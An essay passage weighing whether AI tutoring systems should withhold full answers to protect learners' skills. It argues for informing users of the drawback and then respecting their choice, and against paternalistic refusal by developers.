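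A system has to give some response by default, and a complete answer influences people just as a hint does. If Leo gets a hint with a button that shows the whole proof, he can still choose to see the proof with one click. But if he has to click fifty times a day, the system is no longer offering him much of a choice.

A harder objection is that people can't weigh a drawback they don't notice. The Turkish pupils who had used AI thought they had learned more than they had. This is a good reason to tell Leo about the drawback, or to let him try a problem alone and see, but not to refuse him once he knows. Schools are in a different position because they set the conditions for coursework, as they do for exams, and their pupils are mostly children.

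Liu and colleagues doubt that offering users choices will be enough. They expect measures such as question-asking chatbots and limits on use to be "band-aids", because people will always be tempted to hand work over, and they want developers to train systems for what people can later do alone. That could produce much better partners, but a company would then be deciding how much millions of adults ought to care about their own skills, which raises the paternalism objection on a larger scale. Training a system to predict how its help will affect Leo's skills is easier to defend than training it to decide how much he should care about them. The system can ask him that once, at the start of the course, and apply his answer to his proofs while still telling him the train times.
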